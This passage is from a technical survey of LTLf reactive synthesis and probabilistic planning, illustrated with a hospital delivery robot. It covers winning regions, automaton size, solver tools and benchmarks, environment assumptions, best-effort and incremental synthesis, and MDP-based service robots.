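The order of "for every" and "there is" in the definition reflects whether the robot sees the input before it chooses its move. In this example it sees c first, which is called Mealy semantics. Under Moore semantics it must choose before seeing c, so the definition must require a single y that works for every x. The corridor task is still realisable, but entering is no longer safe, so the robot must always take the ramp. A task such as "enter exactly when the corridor is free" is realisable only under Mealy semantics.

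### The same task without the ramp

If the hospital closes the ramp, the task becomes ◇e ∧ □¬(e ∧ c). The automaton's table then has one fewer column, but the automaton still has three states.

W₀ is still {done}. For "waiting" to be added, the robot needs a move into W₀ for both values of c. If c is false, it can enter. If c is true, entering leads to "failed" and waiting leads back to "waiting", and neither is in W₀. The first round therefore adds no states, so the start state is outside the winning region and the task is unrealisable.

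The environment can defeat any robot by keeping c true forever, because the robot can't finish without entering the corridor, and entering breaks the rule. The formula now implies ◇¬c, meaning that the corridor is free at some point, which the robot cannot influence. The documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, gives the simplest example of the same problem, the specification "eventually a", where a is an input.

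Real cleaners eventually leave, but the specification doesn't include this. The designer can add the assumption that cleaning always ends, or settle for a strategy that does as well as any other.

### Adding a planning domain

In the corridor task, c may change in any way at any time. Most agents work in more structured environments, which a planning domain describes. In 2018 De Giacomo and Sasha Rubin set out the automata theory for planning with LTLf goals in nondeterministic domains. Their central idea is to run the domain and the automaton together as one game. Each state of the game is a pair (s, q), where s is the domain's state and q is the automaton's. If the agent takes an action in s and the outcome is s′, the game moves to (s′, q′), where q′ is the state the automaton reaches from q on reading s′. The agent wins when the game reaches a pair whose automaton state is accepting.

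For the hospital robot at the depot, taking the ramp is a strong plan for ◇ward. Suppose the task also includes the earlier requirement (¬ward) U corridor, which keeps the robot out of the ward until it has reached the corridor. The automaton for both requirements starts in "no corridor yet". If the robot takes the ramp, the pair (depot, no corridor yet) becomes (ward, failed). If it tries the door, it may remain at (depot, no corridor yet), however often it tries. Neither action guarantees success, so the start is no longer in the winning region, even though the building hasn't changed.

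The automaton also supplies memory. A robot that must fetch a sample from the ward and bring it back to the depot has to leave the depot the first time and stop there the second time. Its location is the same both times, so the policy must also use the automaton's state, which shows whether the robot has the sample.

Strong planning is the special case in which the formula is ◇goal. The automaton for this formula has two states, "not yet" and "reached", so it adds nothing important to the domain. The agent picks an action and the environment then picks the outcome, so the controllable preimage of a set S contains the states where some action has all its outcomes in S. This is the same as the strong preimage of S, and the two searches proceed identically in each round.

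Zhu points out that the state space in nondeterministic planning is at most exponential in the length of the description, but in LTLf synthesis it can be doubly exponential. Existing planners therefore cannot simply solve LTLf synthesis problems by exploring the states as they go.

### Why the automaton can be enormous

A deterministic automaton can need far more states than a nondeterministic one for the same requirement. Take "the robot was in the corridor at the tenth instant from the end". A nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states, since it can select one visit to the corridor and count nine more steps. Which visit is the right one depends on when the sequence ends, so a deterministic automaton has to record whether the robot was in the corridor at each of the last ten instants. That takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. For the thirtieth instant from the end, it takes more than a billion.

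This accounts for one exponential. The other comes earlier, from the nondeterministic automaton. A state of that automaton may have to record which of the formula's n parts still have to be satisfied, and there are 2ⁿ combinations. Together, the two exponentials give up to roughly 2^(2ⁿ) states for a formula of length n. At n = 5 this is about 4.3 billion. Adding one to n squares the number, so at n = 6 it is about 18 billion billion.

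Xiao and colleagues note that LTLf synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve it in time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. No algorithm can do fundamentally better on the hardest formulas, and faster computers barely help with those. Solving the game takes time proportional to the size of the automaton, so almost all the difficulty lies in building the automaton.

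The worst case is unusual, and the corridor formula needed only three states. But however few states an automaton has, writing it out in full requires a transition from each state for every possible instant. With v true-or-false variables there are 2ᵛ possible instants, so twenty variables give more than a million transitions per state. Duret-Lutz and colleagues call this the alphabet explosion.

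### How solvers avoid building all of it

Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017), in *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis*, store the automaton as Boolean formulas instead of a graph. Their tool, Syft, numbers the states in binary, so that 20 bits cover more than a million states. A formula w over these bits describes the current winning set, and a set of formulas η gives each bit of the next state. For an agent that moves second, one round of the fixpoint is then a single operation on formulas:

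wᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ ∨ ∀I ∃O. wᵢ(η)

I stands for the input variables and O for the output variables, and wᵢ(η) holds when the next state is in the current winning set. On benchmarks of increasing size, Syft scaled better than a solver that lists states one by one. However, Syft must first get the automaton from an existing program called MONA, and the experiments showed that this step was the main obstacle.

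Compositional tools handle that step by dividing the formula. Lisa splits it wherever "and" joins its top-level parts, and Lydia splits it at every operator. The corridor formula has two parts, ◇(e ∨ r) and □¬(e ∧ c), and each has a two-state automaton. Joining them gives four states. In two of these, the robot has already entered during cleaning. Both reject everything that follows, so the tool can merge them, which leaves the three states in the table. Such a tool often avoids very large intermediate results by shrinking small automata before joining them, but it must finish the whole automaton before the game can begin.

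On-the-fly tools build the automaton and solve the game together. They use formula progression, which splits a formula into what must hold now and what must hold from the next instant on. For "until" the rule is:

φ₁ U φ₂ ≡ φ₂ ∨ (φ₁ ∧ ○(φ₁ U φ₂))

Each state of the automaton is then a formula that describes what is left to do. In the corridor task, "waiting" is the original formula. After the robot takes the ramp, only □¬(e ∧ c) is left, and this is "done". If the robot enters during cleaning, the remaining formula is "false". A solver that starts from the original formula and looks one step ahead finds that the robot can reach an accepting state whether c is true or false. The solver can then stop without working out what follows "done".

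Loops complicate such a search because the solver may return to a state before determining who wins from there. Tople, the tool that Xiao and colleagues built, detects groups of states that can all reach one another and uses a short backward search to determine who wins from the states in each group. It also searches toward the nearest accepting transition first, and it reuses results, since an agent that can win from one formula can win from any formula that the first one implies. Tople performed best overall on the benchmarks they tested, although some other tools solved problems that it did not.

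Duret-Lutz and colleagues combined on-the-fly search with a compact representation in ltlfsynt, which comes with Spot. For each state, the tool stores all transitions in one multi-terminal binary decision diagram. This is a BDD whose paths end in next states instead of "in the set" or "not in the set". For "waiting", the diagram has four questions:

1. Is c true? If so, go to question 2, otherwise to question 3.
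2. Does the robot enter? If so, the next state is "failed". If not, go to question 4.
3. Does the robot enter? If so, the next state is "done". If not, go to question 4.
4. Does the robot take the ramp? If so, the next state is "done", otherwise "waiting".

The diagram can serve as the game board. The environment answers question 1 and the robot answers the rest. The robot can win at question 4 by taking the ramp, so it can also win at questions 2 and 3, and the environment loses whatever it answers at question 1. The order of the questions is the order of play, so putting the outputs first would give the game for a robot that has to choose its outputs before it sees c.

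### How the solvers compare

Researchers compare these tools on problems from SYNTCOMP, the annual reactive synthesis competition. Nike, Lisa and LydiaSyft took the top three places among LTLf tools in 2023 and 2024. Duret-Lutz and colleagues compared ltlfsynt with these three and four other tools, with a limit of 15 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per problem. Even with its preparatory simplifications switched off to make the comparison fairer, ltlfsynt solved more problems than any of the seven. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that ltlfsynt then ranked first among LTLf tools in the 2025 competition.

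The direct translation into shared diagrams probably contributed more to this lead than on-the-fly search did. A version of ltlfsynt that built the whole automaton before solving the game did only slightly worse overall, although the difference was large on some specifications. On-the-fly translation has nevertheless spread to infinite traces, and the September release notes of Spot (2026) list it for the library's main LTL translator.

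Duret-Lutz and colleagues left some specifications out of their comparison because they were too large for any tool, so the results don't show how often synthesis fails. They also left out Tople. They tested whether each tool could decide if a specification was realisable, but not the strategies it produced. All the tools agreed on the answers, which is good evidence that the answers were right. The part of ltlfsynt that writes out a strategy was still preliminary in 2025, and Duret-Lutz and colleagues left ensuring its correctness to later work. This matters for assurance because a theorem about an algorithm does not cover mistakes in the program that implements it.

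A recent alternative is to have a language model propose a solution and a formal tool check it. Schmitt et al. gave large reasoning models specifications in temporal logic and asked for hardware circuits, using feedback from verification tools to correct failed attempts. A circuit that passes the check has the same guarantee as one constructed by a synthesis tool, because the proof is about the circuit itself, however it was produced. But failed proposals don't prove that a specification is unrealisable, whereas an empty round of the fixpoint did prove this for the corridor without a ramp.

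### Tasks that never end

Some agents have to run indefinitely, but LTLf cannot express an endless patrol, because on a finite trace □◇ward only requires ward to hold at the last instant. In 2025 Aminof, De Giacomo, Rubin and Vardi published LTLf+, a logic that describes an infinite trace by stating which of its finite prefixes satisfy an LTLf formula φ.

| Formula | Which prefixes must satisfy φ | Meaning when φ is "in the ward at the last instant" |
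|---|---|---|
| ∀φ | All of them | The robot is always in the ward |
| ∃φ | At least one | The robot visits the ward at some point |
| ∀∃φ | Infinitely many | The robot keeps returning to the ward |
| ∃∀φ | All but finitely many | The robot eventually stays in the ward |

Patrolling is therefore ∀∃φ, and a designer may even write ∀∃(□◇ward), with the inner formula read on finite traces. LTLf+ joins such formulas with "and", "or" and "not", and can express exactly what LTL can. Its advantage is that a solver builds an ordinary DFA for each φ and runs these DFAs side by side, so it never has to make a Büchi automaton deterministic. But the game becomes harder, because the winner now depends on which states recur forever, and solving the general kind of game is PSPACE-complete.

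For many tasks, the game can stay easy to solve. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) studies formulas that use only ∀φ and ∃φ, called obligations. Once some prefix has satisfied φ, ∃φ is true whatever happens later, and once some prefix has violated φ, ∀φ is false for good. Each part of the formula can change its status only once, so in every run the statuses eventually stop changing. Solving such a game takes time proportional to its size. The patrol requirement is not an obligation, but obligations are common in practice, making up 25 of the 55 patterns in a well-known catalogue of specifications and 13 of 25 formulas in another collection.

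De Giacomo and colleagues tested their methods on families of artificial formulas, using a laptop and a ten-minute limit. The methods performed about as well as LTLf synthesis. They did better on one family, apparently because the researchers' tool kept a separate automaton for each goal, while the LTLf tool processed one large formula. The algorithm with the best theoretical running time did poorly because it needed the transitions in a form that made the decision diagrams too large. These results are encouraging, but they come from simple formulas that the researchers designed themselves.

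PPLTL+ works in the same way but describes prefixes in PPLTL, a logic of the past that uses "yesterday" and "since" in place of "next" and "until". PPLTL can express the same properties of finite traces as LTLf, but its automata are at most singly exponential in the length of the formula. Whether a past formula holds now depends only on the present instant and which of its parts held one step ago, so the automaton needs one bit for each part and doesn't have to track guesses about the future. Requirements that people naturally state about the past, such as "the robot has been disinfected since it last left the ward", may take much less computation in this form.

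### When the agent cannot see every input

The corridor robot saw c before it moved. Suppose its camera fails, so that c still changes but the robot never learns its value. In the problem Alon and colleagues define, the strategy may use only the visible inputs, and when the agent stops, the trace must satisfy the formula for every possible history of the hidden inputs. The robot therefore has to choose one stopping point that works for every possible history of c.

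The standard solution tracks a belief state, the set of automaton states the agent could be in given what it has observed. If the blind robot enters the corridor, its belief is {done, failed}, and it can never rule out failure. If it takes the ramp, its belief is {done}, so the ramp is the only winning move. Without the ramp, neither a blind robot nor one that can see has a winning move.

Tracking sets of automaton states can add a third exponential, as it did in a 2020 implementation by Tabajara and Vardi. Alon and colleagues avoid this by storing a belief as a single formula, the conjunction of everything that might be left to do. After the blind robot enters, this formula is □¬(e ∧ c) ∧ false, which simplifies to false. Every such conjunction is a Boolean combination of parts of the original formula, and there are at most doubly exponentially many of these combinations. Synthesis with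 hidden inputs is therefore still 2EXPTIME-complete, the same theoretical complexity as synthesis with all inputs visible.

Alon and colleagues built this method into ltlfsynt and compared it with the 2020 tools, giving each problem 90 seconds. On three families of problems designed with hidden inputs, the new version was on average 28 to 127 times faster than the better of the old tools. On four families of competition problems, it was about 5 to nearly 7,900 times faster. Solving the game during construction, instead of afterwards, made it only 1.2 to 17 times faster, so most of the gain came from the new way of building belief states. The competition problems originally had no hidden inputs, so the team hid half of the inputs at random, which may not resemble what a real robot's sensors miss.

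## What can an agent promise when success cannot be guaranteed or its goals change?

When the hospital closed the ramp, the cleaning task became unrealisable and synthesis returned no strategy. A person in the robot's place would wait for the cleaners to leave. Cao and colleagues call this style of synthesis "all-or-nothing" and point out that real environments are rarely fully hostile. If the environment may do anything, a robot can't guarantee a task that depends on a door opening or a person moving out of the way, and most tasks a hospital would want it to do are of this kind. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker promises that an agent can keep.

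### Limiting what the environment may do

The most direct repair is to tell the synthesis tool that cleaning always ends. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, worked out what such a statement has to mean. They define an environment assumption as a limit on the strategies that the environment may use. An environment strategy γ enforces a formula ω if ω holds whatever the agent does. Then:

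σ achieves φ under ω if, for every γ that enforces ω, Play(σ, γ) satisfies φ.

It is not enough to ask for a strategy that makes the implication "if ω, then φ" true, because an implication is also true when its first part is false. Suppose the robot has a bell, b, and the designer assumes that the robot will ring it at some point and that the corridor will be free then or later: ◇(b ∧ ◇¬c). A robot that never rings the bell makes this assumption false, so a proof that it satisfies the implication would be correct even if the robot stood at the entrance forever.

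Aminof and colleagues prevent this by accepting ω as an assumption only if the environment can enforce it. No environment can make the robot ring its bell, so ◇(b ∧ ◇¬c) fails the test. The formula □(b → ◇¬c) passes, because the cleaners can eventually leave after every ring. The robot then has an honest strategy of entering if the corridor is free and otherwise ringing and waiting. The test can require as much computation as synthesis, since both are 2EXPTIME-complete.

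Once an assumption has passed the test, the implication is useful again, because any strategy that makes it true also achieves φ under ω. But a strategy can achieve φ under ω without making the implication true, as a one-step game from the same paper shows. The environment first decides whether y holds, and the agent then decides whether x holds. The assumption is "if y, then x", which the environment can guarantee only by making y false. The goal, "if y, then not x", is then true whatever the agent does, so every agent strategy achieves it under the assumption. But if y were true, an agent that always chooses x would satisfy the assumption and violate the goal, making the implication false.

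Even so, one problem has a solution exactly when the other does. If no agent strategy makes the implication true, the environment must have a strategy that enforces ω and prevents φ, because one side always has a winning strategy in games of this kind. The assumption permits that environment strategy, and no agent strategy can achieve φ against it, so the problem of achieving φ under ω has no solution either. A tool can therefore run ordinary synthesis on the implication and use whatever strategy it finds.

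This framework also covers the planning problems described earlier. A planning domain is an assumption because it limits which outcomes can follow an action. Strong planning requires no further assumption, while strong cyclic planning also assumes fairness, which an environment can enforce by cycling through each action's outcomes.

### Waiting for a free corridor

For the corridor without a ramp, a natural assumption is □◇¬c, which on infinite traces means that the corridor is free infinitely often. Zhu explains that assumptions need infinite traces even when the task is finite, because the agent may need any number of steps to finish. On finite traces, the formula would require only that the corridor be free at the last instant. Since the robot decides when to stop, the cleaners could guarantee that only by never cleaning.

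The automaton still has the states "waiting", "done" and "failed", but the search for the winning region now contains a second search inside the first:

1. Start with the solved set {done}.
2. Find the largest set T of unsolved states from which the robot can move into the solved set whenever the corridor is free, and can otherwise either do so or stay in T.
3. Add T to the solved set, and repeat until nothing changes.

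"Waiting" joins the winning region in the first round, because the robot can enter the corridor if it is free and wait if it isn't. The start state is now in the winning region, so the task is realisable.

This works only if the robot sees c before it moves. If it has to choose first (Moore semantics), no strategy succeeds, because the environment can put a cleaner in the corridor at the robot's first entry and at no other time. The corridor is then free infinitely often whatever the robot does, so the assumption holds, but the first entry always breaks the rule.

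Zhu describes tools that handle the assumptions □◇α (α holds infinitely often) and ◇□α (α eventually holds forever) directly on the finite automaton, where α is a condition that the environment controls. This avoids the difficult determinization that infinite traces usually require. For other LTL assumptions, a two-stage method first finds the states from which the agent can win without any assumption, then uses the assumption only for the remaining states.

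This makes the guarantee conditional, so it doesn't apply if the cleaners never leave. Even if they do leave, □◇¬c puts no limit on the wait, so a robot that stands at the entrance for a week is still following a winning strategy. Synthesis can't determine whether the assumption is true of a particular hospital.

### Doing as well as any other strategy

Sometimes a designer has no assumption to offer, or the task remains unrealisable under the ones available. In 2021, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, showed how to compute a strategy that does nothing to spoil its own chances needlessly. The definition compares strategies by the environments they can beat:

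- σ₁ dominates σ₂ if σ₁ succeeds against every environment strategy against which σ₂ succeeds.
- σ₁ strictly dominates σ₂ if it also succeeds against at least one more.
- A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it.

If there is an assumption, only the environment strategies that enforce it count.

In the corridor example with no ramp and no assumption, one robot enters the first time it sees the corridor free, and another lets the first chance pass and takes the second. Whenever the second robot succeeds, the corridor has been free at least once, so the first robot would have succeeded too. The first also succeeds if the corridor is free only once. The first robot therefore strictly dominates the second, so the second isn't making its best effort.

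A best-effort strategy always exists. Every history has one of three values. It is winning if some strategy can force success from there, pending if success is possible only with the environment's help, and losing if success is impossible. In a planning domain, a strategy is best-effort exactly when it achieves the full value of every history it can lead to. If a strategy does worse than it could from some history, it can be repaired by replacing everything it does from that point on with something better. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, prove that if this repair continues, the strategies converge to a best-effort one.

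The algorithm for computing best-effort strategies solves two games, one in which the environment opposes the agent and one in which it cooperates. The agent follows the first game's solution wherever it can force success and the second's everywhere else. De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) note that if the environment happens to make the goal enforceable, the agent will then enforce it. If a winning strategy exists from the start, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones.

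The 2021 paper subtitled "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up" showed that best-effort synthesis has the same worst-case complexity as ordinary synthesis, since both are 2EXPTIME-complete. The obvious way of writing the problem in a more general logic gives only an upper bound two exponentials higher. In planning domains, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu found that computing best-effort strategies with their implementation took only slightly more work than computing strong plans.

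But best-effort synthesis doesn't explain why the hospital robot should prefer the door to the lift. Retrying the door is a best-effort strategy, and so is taking the lift, because in some environments the lift runs, the door never opens, and only a robot that starts with the lift succeeds. Neither strategy dominates the other. Aminof and colleagues recognise that such ties occur and suggest assumptions as a way to break them. Under a fairness assumption, retrying the door is a winning strategy, so taking the lift is no longer best-effort.

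The definition also counts all failures as equal, which seems to me the more serious weakness for a safety argument. The robot in the earlier example must choose its move before it sees whether anyone is cleaning. If it never enters the corridor, it fails its task in every environment but disturbs nobody. If it enters at once, it succeeds when the corridor is free and otherwise drives in among the cleaners. Under the definition, entering at once strictly dominates never entering. A designer who combines a safety rule and a task into one best-effort goal may therefore get a robot that risks breaking the safety rule for a chance to complete the task.

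Good-enough synthesis is related but stricter. The strategy must satisfy the formula for every input sequence for which some output sequence would satisfy it. The robot that sees c first can do this by waiting until the corridor is free. The robot that moves first can't, because it would have to know in advance when the corridor will be free. Good-enough strategies therefore don't always exist. *Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (2021) proves that the standard reduction to ordinary synthesis, which works for infinite traces, fails for LTLf, and gives another method.

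### Choosing among several objectives

A designer can avoid the gamble by stating the requirements separately, so that a strategy can satisfy some of them when it can't satisfy all. Cao and colleagues give each objective a value and study what it means to satisfy as much as possible. In their example, a robot has five equally valuable objectives, each to visit a different room. One path always leads to Room 1. On the other, the environment sends the robot either towards Rooms 2 and 3 or towards Rooms 4 and 5.

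| Kind of synthesis | What it maximises | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Max-guarantee | The total value of the objectives that it meets in every execution | Takes the path to Room 1 |
| Max-observation | The total value that it achieves in the worst execution, whichever objectives provide it | Takes the other path and visits two rooms |
| Incremental max-observation | The same worst-case value, recalculated after every history | Takes the other path and visits a third room if it reaches a point where it can ensure one |

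The last row matters if the robot has already visited Room 2 and can choose between Room 3 and a route to both Rooms 4 and 5. Ordinary max-observation allows either choice, because it guaranteed only two rooms at the start, and both choices meet that guarantee. The incremental version takes the route to Rooms 4 and 5, for a total of three rooms.

To compute such strategies, the tool builds one automaton for each objective and runs them side by side. The combined state shows which objectives the trace has satisfied so far, so the states where those objectives are worth at least v form a target set. For max-observation, the tool solves a reachability game for the highest possible v and lowers v until the agent can win. For max-guarantee, it tries particular subsets of the objectives, starting with the most valuable subset. Both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete.

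Cao and colleagues tested their tool on 1,145 unrealisable specifications from the SYNTCOMP competition, each a conjunction of 2 to 50 formulas. They treated each formula as an objective and allowed five minutes per specification on a laptop. Max-guarantee synthesis solved 1,060 specifications. Basic max-observation solved 1,005, and two algorithms for the incremental version solved 1,006 and 1,008. The tool ran out of time on 30 specifications while still translating individual formulas into automata. Others were hard because the target was complicated. For example, there are 4,845 ways to satisfy 16 of 20 objectives.

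Max-observation achieved more than max-guarantee on only 16 specifications, so on these problems, committing to particular objectives in advance usually didn't reduce what could be achieved. But the competition's specifications weren't written as lists of separate objectives. Dropping one formula from a specification may produce a controller nobody would want to run, and the experiment didn't examine whether the resulting strategies were useful.

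With max-guarantee synthesis, the designer can see which objectives will be given up before the robot starts. With max-observation, the designer knows only how much the robot will achieve. Both methods need care when tasks are mixed with safety rules, because they add up the values of the objectives, so enough minor tasks can outweigh a rule about cleaners. Cao and colleagues describe a combination that avoids this, in which the designer names the objectives that the strategy must always meet, and the algorithm maximises the value of what the strategy achieves while meeting them. The mandatory objectives must be realisable together, as they would be if the only one were to stay out of an occupied corridor.

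### Goals that arrive during execution

In all these methods, the goals are fixed before the agent starts. But a nurse may give a hospital robot a second job while it is still doing the first. De Giacomo and colleagues study this problem in *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*. The agent has to switch to a strategy that satisfies the new goal from the moment it arrives and the old goal over the whole execution, including the part that has already happened.

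Suppose the robot's first job is to collect a sample from the ward and bring it to the depot. It has the sample and is on its way back when a nurse asks it to empty a bin in the corridor as well. If it planned for both goals from scratch, it would go back to the ward for another sample. The incremental method proceeds as follows:

1. Take the automaton for the old goal, whose states are "no sample", "sample collected" and "delivered", and run it through the history. Its new start state is "sample collected".
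2. Build an automaton for the new goal, with the states "bin full" and "bin emptied".
3. Take the product of the two, which starts at (sample collected, bin full) and accepts at (delivered, bin emptied).
4. Solve the reachability game on the product.

The first step, which researchers call progressing the automaton, changes only the automaton's starting state. The robot can do this as it acts, with one transition per step. It never has to translate the old formula again, which is usually the part that takes the most computation. If the game has a winning strategy, switching to it preserves the original guarantee, because the old strategy was winning up to the switch and the new one is winning for the old goal after it.

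The alternative is to rewrite the old formula by formula progression, as on-the-fly solvers do, then join it to the new one and translate the result. The rewritten formula can be exponentially longer than the original, but De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this doesn't add a third exponential to the running time, because the smallest automaton for the rewritten formula is never larger than the smallest one for the original. Incremental synthesis is therefore 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goals and polynomial in the length of the history.

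The two methods differ greatly in practice. De Giacomo and colleagues implemented both and gave each program an hour per instance on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. The agent took one action and received one new goal at every step.

| Benchmark | Goals to add | Added with stored automata | Added by rewriting formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping plants alive | 300 | 197 | 128 |
| Running a binary counter | 150 | 65 | 42 |
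| Serving requests | 480 | 404 | 324 |
| Driving with tyres that may go flat | 300 | 226 | 198 |
| Total | 1,230 | 892 | 692 |

On the simplest plant problem, the program with stored automata took 9 seconds on average to add a goal, and the other program took 155 seconds. Neither program could add the first goal for counters of nine or ten bits, because both ran out of time building the automaton for the counter itself. On the largest driving problems, both ran out of memory after the same number of goals.

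On the problems it could start, the stored-automata program took an average of about 4 to 42 seconds to handle a new goal, depending on the problem. That is fast enough for a robot that can stand still while it computes. A vehicle that has to keep moving would add to its history during the computation, and might pass the point from which it could still achieve the new goal. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the definition leaves out computation time.

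An agent can promise to finish the goals it has already accepted, but it can't promise to accept new ones, because they may conflict with the old. The algorithm reliably detects a conflict, since the start of the game is then outside the winning region, but De Giacomo and colleagues leave open what the agent should do next. They suggest either finding the largest set of compatible goals, which may require trying exponentially many combinations, or ranking the goals and keeping the most important ones that are compatible.

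### Keeping an option open

An agent's earlier choices can make a new goal impossible. For example, an agent with several ways to do its first job might choose one that leaves too little battery for anything else. Its strategy would still be correct, because the specification included no battery requirement.

Zhu and De Giacomo (2022), in *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, let a designer protect such options in advance. A duty is a task that the agent must complete, and a right is an optional task that it must remain able to complete until it has finished its duty. In their example, a cleaning robot works in a circular hallway with a charging station near the entrance. Its duty is to clean room A and its right is to recharge. It can fulfil its duty by going in either direction, but only the direction that passes the charging station leaves it with enough power to get back there.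 The robot must therefore go that way to preserve its right, even if it never recharges.

Formally, a strategy σ must enforce the duty d, and after every history that σ can produce, some strategy must still be able to enforce d ∧ r, where r is the right. The algorithm first computes the winning region for d ∧ r, then looks for a strategy that achieves d without leaving that region. It can prepare a second strategy at the same time, for use if the agent decides to exercise its right. This second strategy works from any history the first can produce, so the agent can switch to it without new synthesis.

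The right constrains the agent even if the agent never uses it. Because the agent may exercise it at the very first step, the problem is realisable only if d ∧ r is, just as if recharging were also a duty, although the agent doesn't actually have to recharge. The method can also make the robot refuse work, such as a request to clean room B as well when doing so would leave too little power to reach the charger.

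The problem is again 2EXPTIME-complete. An agent with many rights may want to exercise any of exponentially many combinations of them, so Zhu and De Giacomo advise storing the winning regions and computing a strategy only when the agent asks for one. They expect a single right to add little overhead compared with ordinary LTLf synthesis, but they report no experiments.

In their account the agent decides whether to exercise a right, but the mathematics is the same whoever decides. A hospital could write "return to the depot" as a right and leave the choice to a nurse. The robot would then avoid any route from which it couldn't both finish its job and come back when called. It would still finish the job first if the new strategy put the tasks in that order, so a hospital that wants the robot back immediately would have to write that into the formula.

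## What can be guaranteed when outcomes are a matter of chance or the agent learns?

Best-effort synthesis gave the hospital robot no reason to prefer the door to the lift, because its model lists the possible outcomes of each action but not how often each occurs. Suppose the hospital's records show that the lift reaches the ward on 95% of rides and jams on the other 5%, and that the door opens on 80% of tries. Adding these numbers turns the planning domain into a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each outcome of an action has a probability. The agent still chooses its actions, but chance now determines the outcomes instead of an opponent.

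### Guarantees with a number attached

An MDP's transition function P gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. For each available action, these probabilities add up to 1. They depend only on the current state and action, so the door has the same 80% chance of opening on the tenth try as on the first.

A probabilistic specification sets a limit on the chance that a temporal formula holds:

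P≥0.99 [◇ward]

P≥0.99 [◇≤2 ward]

The upper formula requires the robot to reach the ward with probability at least 0.99. The lower one requires it to do so within two steps.

Such a guarantee is weaker than a winning strategy, and somebody has to decide whether the probability is high enough. A robot that succeeds with probability 0.99 and makes 100 trips a day will fail about once a day. On the other hand, the guarantee can now take into account that the robot retries the door. An execution in which the door never opens is still possible, but the probability of n failures in a row is 0.2ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The robot therefore reaches the ward with probability 1, and the designer doesn't have to add a fairness assumption.

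### How a model checker finds the best strategy

Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm compute the highest probability that any strategy can achieve, along with a strategy that achieves it. They first run the MDP and the task's automaton side by side, as in planning without probabilities, and mark the pairs whose automaton state is accepting as goals. They then have to find the best chance of reaching a goal, usually by value iteration. It starts with V₀(s) = 1 for goal states and V₀(s) = 0 for all others, and repeats one calculation:

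Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) Vₖ(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′, and goal states keep the value 1. Vₖ(s) is then the best chance of reaching a goal from s within k steps. In the corridor it is 1 after a single round. At the depot, the calculation goes like this:

| Steps allowed | Lift first | Door first | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | Lift |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99 | Door |
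| 3 | 0.95 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.998 | Door |
| No limit | 0.95 | 1 | Door |

With one step left, the robot can reach the ward in time only by taking the lift. With two, it should try the door first and take the lift if the door stays shut. Each further step cuts the chance of failure by four-fifths. The robot therefore has to keep track of how many steps it has left. Without a deadline, it could always try the door. *Multi-objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2017) extended PRISM to produce robot controllers for such deadlines.

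The automaton matters when the task restricts the route. If the robot must also stay out of the ward until it has reached the corridor, a successful lift ride breaks the rule and does not complete the task. The best chances of success within one, two, three and four steps become 0, 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992. A hospital that requires a chance of at least 0.99 must now allow four steps instead of two.

Without a deadline, the values approach 1 but never reach it, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. A common rule is to stop when a round changes no value by more than a small tolerance, but the values can still be far from correct at that point. Suppose the door were the only way out and opened once in 10,000 tries. The depot's value would rise from 0 to 0.0001, and a program with a tolerance of 0.001 would stop there, although the correct answer is 1. Linear programming avoids this problem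 by solving for all the values together.

### Service robots in offices and a care home

The hospital example uses invented probabilities, but the robots in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) collected data for theirs while working. Each robot's map of a building consists of locations joined by edges, and the robot records whether each attempt to travel along an edge succeeds and how long it takes. A statistical model then predicts the chance of success and the expected travel time for a given time of day. Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues suggest building this model with the method in *Now or later?* (Pulido Fentanes, Lacerda and colleagues), which predicts whether navigation will succeed from long-term experience.

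In one illustration, a robot travelling between two points at 9 a.m. arrives with probability 0.7, ends up somewhere else with probability 0.2, and gets stuck and needs human help with probability 0.1. At lunchtime, when the area is crowded, the probability of getting stuck rises to 0.4. The planner uses the probabilities predicted for the time of the task and treats them as fixed while it plans. This keeps the MDP small enough to solve on the spot, but ignores changes in the probabilities during the task.

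Many office tasks have no strategy that succeeds with probability 1, because a door may be closed all day. Lacerda and colleagues' planner therefore has three aims, in order of priority: to maximise the probability of finishing the whole task, to maximise progress if the task becomes impossible, and to minimise the expected time. It measures progress by how close the task's automaton is to an accepting state.

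They tried this on a simulated floor with six rooms, where each door is open with probability 0.9. The robot had to visit three rooms without ever entering a spot in front of a fire exit. The best possible chance of success is 0.9³ = 0.729, and the planner achieved it by taking a detour, because the direct route would have put the robot in the forbidden spot one time in five. The expected time was 17.27 seconds overall, 18.27 for successful runs and 14.58 for failed runs, which are shorter because the robot has fewer rooms to visit.

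Robots using this planning model ran for more than eight months in total as part of STRANDS, a European project on long-term autonomy. Their sites included a care home in Vienna and two English office buildings. The largest site was an innovation centre in Milton Keynes of more than 2,000 square metres, where a robot carried objects between staff. The map had 94 locations and four doors that somebody had to hold open. The MDP for a delivery had 10,976 states, or 16,672 once combined with the task's automaton, and the robot took less than seven seconds to build it, solve it and turn the result into a plan.

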